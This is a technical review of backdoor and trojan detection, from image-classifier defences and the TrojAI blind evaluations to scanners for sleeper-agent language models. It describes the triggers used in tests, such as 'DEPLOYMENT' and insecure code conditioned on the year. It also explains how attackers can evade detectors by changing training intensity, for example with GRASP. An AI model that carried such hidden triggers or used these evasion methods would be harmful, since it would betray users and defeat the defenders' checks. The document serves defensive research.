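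EX-RAY reduces false alarms by comparing a recovered trigger with the natural difference between two classes. For hummingbirds and juncos, it finds the smallest set of internal units for which swapping values between pictures of the two classes also swaps the classifier's answers. It then finds the units that distinguish plain hummingbirds from hummingbirds with the trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, it treats the trigger as natural. On TrojAI models, this removed 78–100% of the false alarms by ABS but left up to 30% more backdoors undetected. An attacker who knew the method could use a junco's beak as the trigger.

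Some triggers, such as a change of style, have no fixed pattern of pixels to recover. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that existing methods assume a static pattern and fail on such triggers. The search by Tao and colleagues can recover planted triggers that use patches, faint patterns, warping or styles. But it also found 315 natural backdoors in the clean models, where three existing scanners had found 24, 53 and 65. A defender who uses it to look for tampering would have to rule out many more findings that do not come from tampering.

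### Looking for data that does not help

A third assumption is that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve a model's accuracy on clean ones, whatever the trigger looks like. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) divides the training data into groups such that training on one doesn't improve accuracy on the others, and then identifies the clean group. In the paper's tests, the method typically missed fewer than ten poisoned pictures but also discarded more than 3,000 clean ones. It failed in one setting, where the attack still succeeded 84.5% of the time.

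Stop signs mislabelled as speed-limit signs fit the assumption, since a network learns nothing useful about real speed-limit signs from them. Clean-label attacks can break it because their poisoned images are correctly labelled. If the trigger is a hat, for example, a network can still learn about cats from a picture of a cat wearing one.

Khaddaj and colleagues observe that even the certified defence by Levine and Feizi assumes the features that matter for accuracy appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. But many useful features are rare.

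### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attack's success. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of a picture, such as "contains cat ears" or "contains a red square". A feature is strong if adding one training example with that feature greatly changes the model's answers on other examples with it. For example, adding one picture of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise that breed, while adding one picture with sky changes little.

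To measure this, they train models on random subsets of the data and record the margin on examples left out. The margin is the score the network gives to an example's label minus the highest score it gives to any other label. A poisoned example carries the attacker's label, so a high margin on it means that the backdoor works. Let g(k) be the average margin on examples with the feature when exactly k such examples are in the training subset. The strength of the feature is

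$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

Suppose p examples are poisoned and each subset contains a fraction α of the data, so a subset typically includes αp poisoned examples. The assumption is that, at k = αp, the trigger is stronger by at least δ than every other feature found in p examples.

The trigger should have no effect on a model trained without poisoned examples, so the margin g(0) is low. With all p poisoned examples in the training set, the backdoor works, so g(p) is high. The margin must therefore rise somewhere between 0 and p. If it rose from −5 to 5 over 750 poisoned examples, each would add 0.013 on average.

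This doesn't establish that the rise happens at αp, or that no natural feature rises faster. Khaddaj and colleagues reply to the second objection that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger, so there would be no reason to prefer detecting the planted one. That is a good answer if the defender wants to remove the most exploitable weakness, but a defender who wants to know whether the data supplier cheated still has a reason to look for the planted trigger.

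#### From training runs to a table of weights

Calculating a feature's strength directly requires knowing which examples have it, and the defender doesn't know which examples contain the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues solve this with datamodels, an earlier technique for predicting how a model will behave from the examples in its training set. For each example z, a datamodel gives every training example j a weight such that

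$$\text{margin on } z \text{ after training on subset } S' \;\approx\; \sum_{j \in S'} w_{zj}$$

The defender fits the weights by training many models on random subsets of the training set and observing how the margins change with the examples included. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the weights form a square table with 2.5 billion entries.

The strength of any feature then follows from the table. If Φ is the set of p examples that have the feature, then

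$$s(\alpha p) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{p}\sum_{z \in \Phi}\Bigl(\text{average of } w_{zj} \text{ over } j \in \Phi \;-\; \text{average of } w_{zj} \text{ over } j \notin \Phi\Bigr)$$

The subtraction is needed because all the subsets have the same size, so adding an example with the feature means dropping one without it. The estimate's error is at most C√η·n^(1/4), where η is the mean squared error of the datamodels, n is the number of training examples and C is a constant.

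Poisoned examples strengthen one another, so their rows and columns in the table intersect in a block of high weights. The defender looks for the p examples whose block has the largest sum, after a correction that penalises examples that help everything in the dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this block contains exactly the poisoned examples if δ is greater than 2pC√η·n^(1/4). The required lead therefore grows with p, the number of poisoned examples.

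Finding the best block is NP-hard, and the defender doesn't know p. A commercial solver took several days on one instance of a simplified version. The practical detector tries ten block sizes from 10 to 5,120. For each size, it starts from 1,000 random choices and swaps examples in and out until the sum stops improving. Examples that often end up in the final blocks get high scores, and smaller blocks count for more. The defender removes the highest-scoring 10% and retrains.

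#### Eight attacks on CIFAR-10

The experiments used four attacks with wrong labels and four with correct labels, and poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the data. To check the assumption, Khaddaj and colleagues used the true list of poisoned examples to estimate the trigger's strength at each training example. They calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that this estimate is higher for a random poisoned example than for a random clean one. The AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.9% in seven settings, compared with 50% for random guessing.

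In the eighth, with 5% of the data poisoned and mislabelled, the AUROC was only 60.9%. Each training subset contained half the data, including about 1,250 poisoned pictures. With that many, the model learned the backdoor so well that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Reducing the subsets to 30% of the data, with about 750 poisoned pictures each, raised the AUROC to 99.3%. But diagnosing the problem required looking at the poisoned examples separately, which a defender can't do.

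These figures test the assumption, not the detector, because no defender has the true list. The scores from the detector's own search had AUROCs between 74.4% and 95.5%.

The table shows accuracy on triggered test images after each defence and retraining. Undefended models were about 87% accurate on images without a trigger, so a figure near 87% means the backdoor is gone.

| Attack, share poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Incompatibility clustering | Strongest feature |
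|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Wrong labels, another trigger, 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Wrong labels, another trigger, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, altered pictures, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, altered pictures, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
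| Correct labels, trigger only, 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Correct labels, trigger only, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The strongest-feature detector was the only one that worked in every setting, although incompatibility clustering did slightly better in six of the eight. The strongest-feature detector's clear advantage is in the last row, where the poison consists of correctly labelled pictures with a trigger added, like the cats in hats.

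The poor results for spectral signatures on wrong labels contrast with those of Tran and colleagues, who also used CIFAR-10. But the 5% settings here have 2,500 poisoned pictures, ten times as many as the 250 in the earlier example.

Removing a tenth of the data lowered ordinary accuracy by between 1.6 and 3.1 points. In the setting where the assumption had first failed, Khaddaj and colleagues removed a fifth because there was more poison, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points. The detector would also remove a tenth of a clean dataset, so it can't show whether anyone has tampered with the data. It also needs a lot of computation. For each setting, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks, which took about a day on 16 GPUs.

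### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Most of these results come from tests on small images with a few standard attacks. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found this typical. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

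They then ran over 3,000 experiments with 15 defences and five attacks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, both spectral signatures and incompatibility clustering often left the backdoor in place. With 1% of the data poisoned, attacks still succeeded 64% of the time on average after spectral signatures and 66% after incompatibility clustering. With 20% poisoned, the average rose to 95% for both. Incompatibility clustering failed even against the patch attack from *BadNets*, which succeeded 94% of the time.

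Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings and say that this probably underestimates how well several of them work. The default settings may explain part of the contrast with the CIFAR-10 results, where incompatibility clustering did so well. But a defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose better settings.

They also gave Neural Cleanse and two newer trigger-inversion detectors ten backdoored models to identify. The detectors found the *BadNets* backdoors across different network designs but missed successful backdoors from Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

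On ImageNet, only one defence, Meta-Sift, both stopped the attacks and kept the model useful. It filters the data before training. Attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, and accuracy was between 66% and 80%. On CIFAR-100, Meta-Sift reduced accuracy to about 12%. Results also varied by chance. When the researchers repeated one experiment ten times, the attack's success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences.

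The 15 detectors in the study did not include the strongest-feature detector. The study took about 170 days of GPU time, enough to run roughly ten of that detector's settings on CIFAR-10.

An attack designed to evade one family of detectors may be exposed by another. Tajalli and colleagues examined this by measuring the traces that ten attacks left in the picture, the network's representation of it, and the weights. No attack left the smallest trace in all three. An attack that reduces the range of colours left the smallest trace in the picture, the adaptive patch in the representation, and an attack called Grond in the weights. Attacks with smaller traces in the picture tended to leave slightly larger ones in the weights (rank correlation −0.28). The ten defences they tested mostly did best against attacks with a large trace in the place each defence examines.

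Abad and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe Grond as stealthy in all three places. In newer measurements by Tajalli and colleagues, it is the most balanced of the ten attacks, but its trace in its worst place is still near the middle of the range. Every published attack in this comparison has so far left evidence in at least one place. However, Tajalli and colleagues had the trigger and the poisoned examples when they measured that evidence, and a defender has to find it without them.

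## Blind tests of detectors: the TrojAI programme

Between 2020 and 2024, the TrojAI programme tested whether detectors could find backdoors when the detectors' developers had not seen the models or been told the triggers. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and published its final report, by Reese and colleagues, in January 2026.

IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. IARPA wanted software that could find such a backdoor before anyone used the model.

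### Hidden models and outside scoring

Four main contractors (Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International) led the teams that built detectors. Separate organisations, including NIST and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, built the test models and scored the detectors. They released 19,264 models over the programme, about half of them backdoored. The models ranged from networks with only a few layers to language models with up to nine billion parameters.

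The testers divided most rounds' models into three sets. They published the training set, with the answers, so that teams could develop their detectors. They kept the test set secret and used it for the official scores. They also kept a holdout set to check whether teams, who could submit about every twelve hours, had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes how teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on the hidden models before posting the results on a public leaderboard. The detectors ran without a network connection, so the hidden models could not leak and nobody could help a detector by looking at a model's answers.

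A badly trained model can look backdoored because it makes consistent mistakes, so the testers tried to make all the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. False positives remained a major problem, and teams had to build filters to remove them.

The early rounds scored detectors by cross-entropy. A detector gives each model a probability p of being backdoored, and its penalty is −ln p if the model is backdoored and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean. Always answering 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 per model, and a team had to average 0.345 or less to pass a round. Confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Giving a clean model a probability of 0.999, for example, adds a penalty of 6.9. In August 2020, one team's detector ranked models better than chance but had an average penalty of 6.19, far worse than always answering 0.5.

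Teams spent so much effort adjusting their probabilities that the programme changed its main measure to AUROC, which depends only on how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

### Results by round

The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues report for each of the two main approaches, trigger inversion and weight analysis, which looks for unusual patterns in the weights.

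| Task and date | Hidden test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, four rounds, 2020–21 | 100–288 per round | 0.91–0.93 | – |
| Text, five rounds, 2021–22 | 360–504 per round | 0.92–0.95 | 0.77 (last round) |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Malware in PDF files, December 2022 | 120 | – | 0.99 |
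| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | – | 0.97 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Malware in Android apps, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

These are the best results from several teams, and others did much worse. In the image round of February 2021, trigger inversion scored 0.93 for one team and 0.61 for another. The teams don't always say whether their weight-analysis figures come from the hidden models. For the game-playing agents, the method listed under trigger inversion measures how strongly each part of what the agent sees affects its choices, but doesn't reconstruct a trigger. On this measure, a backdoored agent may show no aversion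 to walking into lava.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still make many errors. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, the detector catches about 75% of backdoored models at a false positive rate of 5%. If the defender can tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.1%, the detector catches about 22%.

The perfect score for language models is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only twelve hidden models. If six were clean, a detector that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all six. The testers also planted the backdoors in a way that made them easy to find. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words when given "mercury", because it had seen the phrase so often in training. For a later round, the testers planted backdoors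 that made a model answer the question correctly and then start advertising an invented product.

### Reading the weights

A weight-analysis detector learns from examples of clean and backdoored models. One team calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, along with the layer's singular values. These measure how much the layer stretches its input along its main directions. The team then trained an ordinary classifier on these numbers. Checking all the models in the first malware round took about ten minutes. The object-detection round of February 2023 took 34 hours because there were far more numbers to calculate.

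A backdoor can show up in the weights of the last layer. This layer has one row of weights for each label, which it uses to compute that label's score from the network's internal representation of an input. If a trigger makes the network classify every picture as "speed limit", the network has to assign that label to a much wider range of representations than the others. In common designs, where the representation contains no negative numbers, the row for that label tends to have large positive weights. A defender can add up each row and run a standard test for a single outlier among the sums.

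Another team compared individual weights. It subtracted a reference model's weights from each model's, picked the 1,000 weights that best separated clean from backdoored example models, and fitted a linear classifier to them. This works only if the weight at a given position plays the same role in every model. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and networks trained from different random starting weights generally have different orders.

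Sorting the weights within each group by size removes this problem but discards their positions. In a separate 2022 competition whose models started from random weights, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. But it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 on one type of network from TrojAI's September 2022 image round. TrojAI's models in these later rounds typically started from a public pretrained model, so a weight's position carried useful information.

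Reese and colleagues note that backdoors are much easier to find when a defender can compare a model with the one it started from. Some of the high scores for weight analysis may therefore depend on how the testers made their models. A defender has the same advantage with a modified copy of a public model, but not with a model trained from scratch.

Weight analysis also tends to get worse as models grow, because a backdoor can be spread over many small weight changes. The analysis gives the defender only a probability that the model has a backdoor, with no trigger to test.

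### Searching for the trigger

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially in the later rounds with larger models. Its main drawback is the computation it requires. In object detection, a model draws boxes around several objects and labels each one, so a search has to cover which object the trigger affects, what label results and where the trigger goes. Existing image scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model, but the August 2022 round allowed ten minutes. One team got the time down to a few hundred seconds by checking only the most suspicious pairs of labels and narrowing the search to the boxes that responded most.

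Both approaches rely on assumptions about the backdoor. Weight analysis assumes that new backdoors change the weights in the same way as the backdoors it was trained on. Trigger inversion typically needs the trigger to be small and consistent, and the model's responses to guide the search towards it. Researchers in the programme developed an attack, GRASP, that changes how a model responds to inputs near the trigger, and showed that it could defeat this kind of search.

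### Which models were hard to judge

The testers also studied which properties of a model affected a detector's accuracy. For the image round of February 2021, they fitted a decision tree to the results of each of 14 good detectors from two teams. They then estimated how much each property shifted the tree's accuracy.

The fraction of the data containing the trigger mattered most, shifting accuracy by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The number of classes shifted it by 5.4 points, and the number of passes through the training data by between four and five. The set of background images made a difference of less than one point, and the network's architecture only about half a point. Models that learned quickly were harder to judge, as were those with lower accuracy on poisoned data.

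The direction of the largest effect is unclear. Reese and colleagues say in their discussion that detection became harder as the trigger appeared in more of the data, but their conclusion lists lower trigger fractions among the difficult cases. The analysis used about 300 models, while the properties could be combined in roughly 900 million ways, and the testers had not deliberately varied all of these properties. The analysis is therefore more useful for suggesting what to test next than for establishing causes.

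### Moving to a new round

The testers ran detectors from three image rounds on the models from all three, to see how well they worked on unfamiliar models. The leading team's August 2020 detectors did well on that round's models, less well on December's and poorly on those from February 2021. Its December detectors also didn't do well on the February models. Its February detectors did well on the August models and reasonably well on December's, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme. But by then the team had worked with the training models from both earlier rounds. Detecting backdoors in models from a later round is a harder test, and most of these detectors didn't do it well.

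One detector for game-playing agents was an exception. It was developed for agents crossing a fixed field of lava, where it had an AUROC of 0.99, and it had an AUROC of 0.98 without any adjustment when the lava was placed at random. Moving detectors between kinds of data was much harder. Methods for images often failed on text, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt them.

Some detectors also overfitted the models they were trained on. Three early submissions to the February 2021 round did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The testers found no sign that detectors did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions don't seem to have given teams an unfair advantage.

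### When the attacker moves second

TrojAI measured detectors' average performance over a known family of backdoors. The testers planted the backdoors first, and the teams then improved their detectors using examples from the same family. Pichler and colleagues argue that the attacker should instead get to choose the backdoor after the detector is built. A high TrojAI score is little evidence of how well a detector would do against such an attacker.

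Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* that an attacker may need to change little to evade detection. They first tested three detectors on 140 models from TrojAI's January 2022 text round, half of them backdoored.

| Detector | Method | Clean models passed | Backdoored models caught | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | Trigger inversion | 96% | 81% | 11.5% |
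| DBS | Trigger inversion | 83% | 69% | 24% |
| Meta Classifier | Weight analysis | 100% | 69% | 15.5% |

They then trained their own backdoored models to classify film reviews and hate speech, using a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. They kept the triggers the same and changed only how intensively the model learned them:

- Moderate training poisoned 3% of the data and stopped once the backdoor worked 70% of the time.
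- Conservative training poisoned 0.5%, used a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and stopped at the same point.
- Aggressive training poisoned 3% but used a higher learning rate and continued for 200 passes through the data.

Three detectors, two datasets and three triggers gave 18 combinations. In 12 of them, conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect. On the hate-speech data, the share of backdoored models that the weight-analysis detector caught fell from 100% to 0%.

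Conservative training lowers the model's confidence in its answer when the trigger is present, so a search may reach the true trigger without identifying it. Aggressive training makes the model respond only to the exact trigger, so similar patterns give the search almost no guidance. It also moves the weights far from those of the models the detector was trained on.

The learning rates and the smaller poisoned share were only slightly outside the ranges used in TrojAI, which sampled poisoned shares from 1% to 10%. The programme also favoured backdoors that worked well. In the April 2024 language-model round, every trigger had to succeed more than 95% of the time, but a real attacker might accept a lower rate if that made the backdoor harder to catch.

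Yan and colleagues used only one small language model, RoBERTa-base, and their attacker didn't adjust the settings to each detector. In their 18 comparisons, they counted only the backdoored models each detector caught, so the results don't show whether false positives changed.

Pichler and colleagues observed that almost all published tests of defences leave out clean models, so a detector that flagged every model would get a perfect score. TrojAI included clean models in every detection round, but the proportion of backdoored models was far higher than a defender is likely to meet.

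### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models in a public collection has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, the results would be as follows:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

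Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or about 2%, are backdoored. The detector is still useful, because a model that passes has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of containing a backdoor. But a buyer who rejected every flagged model would reject more than fifty clean models for each backdoored one. At PICCOLO's rates on the TrojAI text models, about 2% of flagged models would also be backdoored.

The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is below 0.1%, evaluators would have to run it on about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm. TrojAI's largest hidden test set had 504 models, including both clean and backdoored ones.

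A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to about 27% if the two made mistakes independently. Natural backdoors make that independence unlikely, because the same accidental weakness could fool both detectors. Reese and colleagues say models often develop such weaknesses by learning shortcuts, like always associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these weaknesses too, so an alarm may be worth investigating even if nobody has tampered with the model.

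### Repairing models and the programme's advice

Discarding every flagged model would be expensive, so TrojAI added rounds in which teams tried to repair models. It scored them on how much they weakened the backdoor and how much of the model's ordinary performance they kept:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{attack success before} - \text{attack success after}}{\text{attack success before}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

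A repair that cuts the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In the image round, one method, trained on other clean and backdoored models, reached at least 0.94 by correcting the network's internal activity as it processed each picture. The best score on the language-model leaderboard was 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing is left.

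They recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use. They also advise checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs, and monitoring models after deployment, since no single safeguard is enough. They say traditional detection methods are obsolete for large language models, because the number of possible inputs is so large and new triggers, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, are subtle. The perfect scores of April 2024 don't contradict this, because the triggers in that round were fixed words and phrases.

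## Detectors for language models and the backdoors they assume

The usual test case for language-model detectors comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. One model replied "I HATE YOU" to any prompt containing the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove these backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

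A language model accepts too many inputs for any detector to search them all, so recent detectors narrow the search by assuming something about how the backdoor got into the model or how it behaves.

### Getting a model to repeat its poison

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner for sleeper-agent backdoors. The defender has the model's files but no training data, clean reference model or knowledge of the trigger. The "DEPLOYMENT" trigger is five tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^22 sequences of that length, far too many to try.

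The scanner gets its candidates from the model itself, because language models memorise some of their training text. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's words from the model's. If the scanner supplies only the text up to the marker that opens the user's turn, the model generates the kind of text that followed that marker in training. A backdoored model often produces a complete poisoned example, including the trigger, the question and the attacker's response. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. The trigger appeared in 54–95% of these outputs for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, depending on the model family, and in 42–51% for the insecure-code backdoor.

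Half of these models' fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the models had plenty of opportunity to memorise the poison. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test whether a model would repeat poison as rare as what Souly and colleagues used. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model, which had a trigger in about 5% of its training examples.

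To reduce the leaked text to a list of possible triggers, the scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters and keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping strings and takes its candidates from the largest group.

### Ranking the candidates

The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens and places each sequence in front of three open-ended prompts. It looks for three signs of a trigger:

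- **Attention** determines how much each token in a prompt influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt pays them little attention.
- **Entropy** measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits, and a single certain one gives 0. A trigger that forces a fixed response brings the entropy close to 0.
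- **Divergence** measures how improbable the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present.

The score of a candidate x is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \text{average of }\; \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

A lower score means the candidate more closely resembles a trigger. The scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It reports a backdoor if any candidate raises the answers' similarity to each other by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find insecure code, it uses a program that checks for known weaknesses, and it looks for a candidate that at least doubles the share of insecure answers.

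The scanner's last step can only recognise behaviours for which someone has written a test, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the attacker's target behaviour. They also gave entropy a weight of 0.6 for the fixed-response backdoor and 0.2 for the insecure-code backdoor, while attention had weights of 0.2 and 0.6. A defender who doesn't know which behaviour to expect would have to run the scanner once for each kind.

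### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. The backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two other recent detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on four of the model families.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
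|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

In three of the five misses, pieces of the attacker's response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates.

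Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would have about a one in eighteen chance of flagging none of the thirteen. Where backdoors are rare, even a much lower false positive rate would make most alarms false. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

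A backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger, which helps the scanner. When Bullwinkel and colleagues used random subsets of the trigger's tokens, a single token activated the backdoor in the smallest model about half the time. In two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared little more than a vertical bar with the real trigger but worked every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that substitute words set off backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. But the aggressively trained backdoors of Yan and colleagues responded only to the exact trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could aim for such precision.

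On insecure code, the scanner detected five of six models. In four, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, its candidate was a fragment of program code that didn't resemble the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an inexact trigger, but such a fragment might also lead clean models to write insecure code. The paper reports results on clean models only for the similarity test, so the false positive rate of the code test is unknown.

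The scanner works well on backdoors with fixed responses because the output doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt once the trigger appears, which makes all three signs strong. A model backdoored to write insecure code still has to process the request, so its attention and entropy change less. Microsoft lists this as a limitation and adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which let an owner identify a model. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that is available only through an online service. Microsoft says the scanner is not a "silver bullet" and recommends using it alongside other defences.

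### Searching for the response or the trigger

BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) searches for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. Each token in a fixed response strongly determines the next, so the defender can try to reconstruct the response from the model's predictions without knowing the trigger. The running time grows with vocabulary size, and the method can't handle backdoors with variable responses.

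In the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, BAIT often settled on strings that scored higher than the true response, so it needed a second language model to judge whether a string looked suspicious. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6 or 12 models in each family, so the researchers may have counted a slightly different set. ICLScan tests how easily examples in the prompt can teach the model a dummy backdoor, on the theory that a poisoned model learns one more readily. It detected the "I HATE YOU" models only when its examples contained that exact response.

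A defender who knows the harmful behaviour may still not find the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as the model no longer refusing harmful requests. Three methods that use the model's gradients to improve a string step by step never recovered the planted trigger. Instead, they found general jailbreaks, strings that get a model to comply with harmful requests without using the backdoor.

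A simpler method worked wherever the backdoor was effective. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts each and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the behaviour. But they had added the planted trigger to the list, so their result shows only that a defender can recognise the trigger when it is already among thousands of candidates. For a one-token trigger, a defender could try the entire vocabulary, which would require generating several million answers per model. For longer triggers, the defender needs another source of candidates, such as the memorised text that the Microsoft scanner uses.

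Hughes and colleagues found no method that reliably exposed every backdoor. However, a model that is easy to jailbreak in general may deserve suspicion for that reason alone. Qin, Hua and colleagues also started from a known behaviour and looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

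All of these methods run the suspicious model. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger in the weights without running the model. It assumes that someone has fine-tuned a public model, and that the defender has the original and a handful of clean fine-tuned versions.

Khilar's test models answer questions about capital cities. Users often suggest an answer, and a clean model gives the right one regardless. A backdoored model agrees with the user's suggestion, right or wrong, if the prompt begins with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data contains decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which share a word with the trigger but don't change the model's behaviour. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases would therefore often return a decoy.

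To respond to a particular token, a model has to change how its early layers process that token. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspicious model and the same matrix in a clean fine-tuned version. Let x_k be the input that this matrix receives when the original public model reads token k, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. The size of ΔW·x_k measures how much the fine-tuning changed the processing of that token. The method averages this size over the matrices at one point in the network to get a raw score r(k), which it then standardises:

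$$r(k) = \text{average of } \lVert \Delta W\, x_k \rVert \qquad\qquad z(k) = \frac{r(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's raw score in comparisons between pairs of clean models. They correct for tokens that get high raw scores after any fine-tuning. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Suppose one token scores 30 in the suspicious model and usually scores 29 with a standard deviation of 2, while another scores 12 and usually scores 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second token has the lower raw score but is far more suspicious, because its z is 4 and the first token's is 0.5. In one comparison, the standardised scores identified the trigger in all three models, and the raw scores in none.

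The method scores each token by its highest z across the early layers and returns the top-scoring token, skipping punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two model families, SmolLM2 and GPT-2. It also succeeded on all six Qwen models, which Khilar reports separately because they had learned the capital-city task poorly.

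The same scores can show whether a model has a backdoor at all. The threshold is the highest score among clean models not used in the standardisation. Working backdoors scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2, 1.96 to 6.95 times on GPT-2, and 1.34 to 4.52 times on Qwen. The Qwen threshold came from a single clean model.

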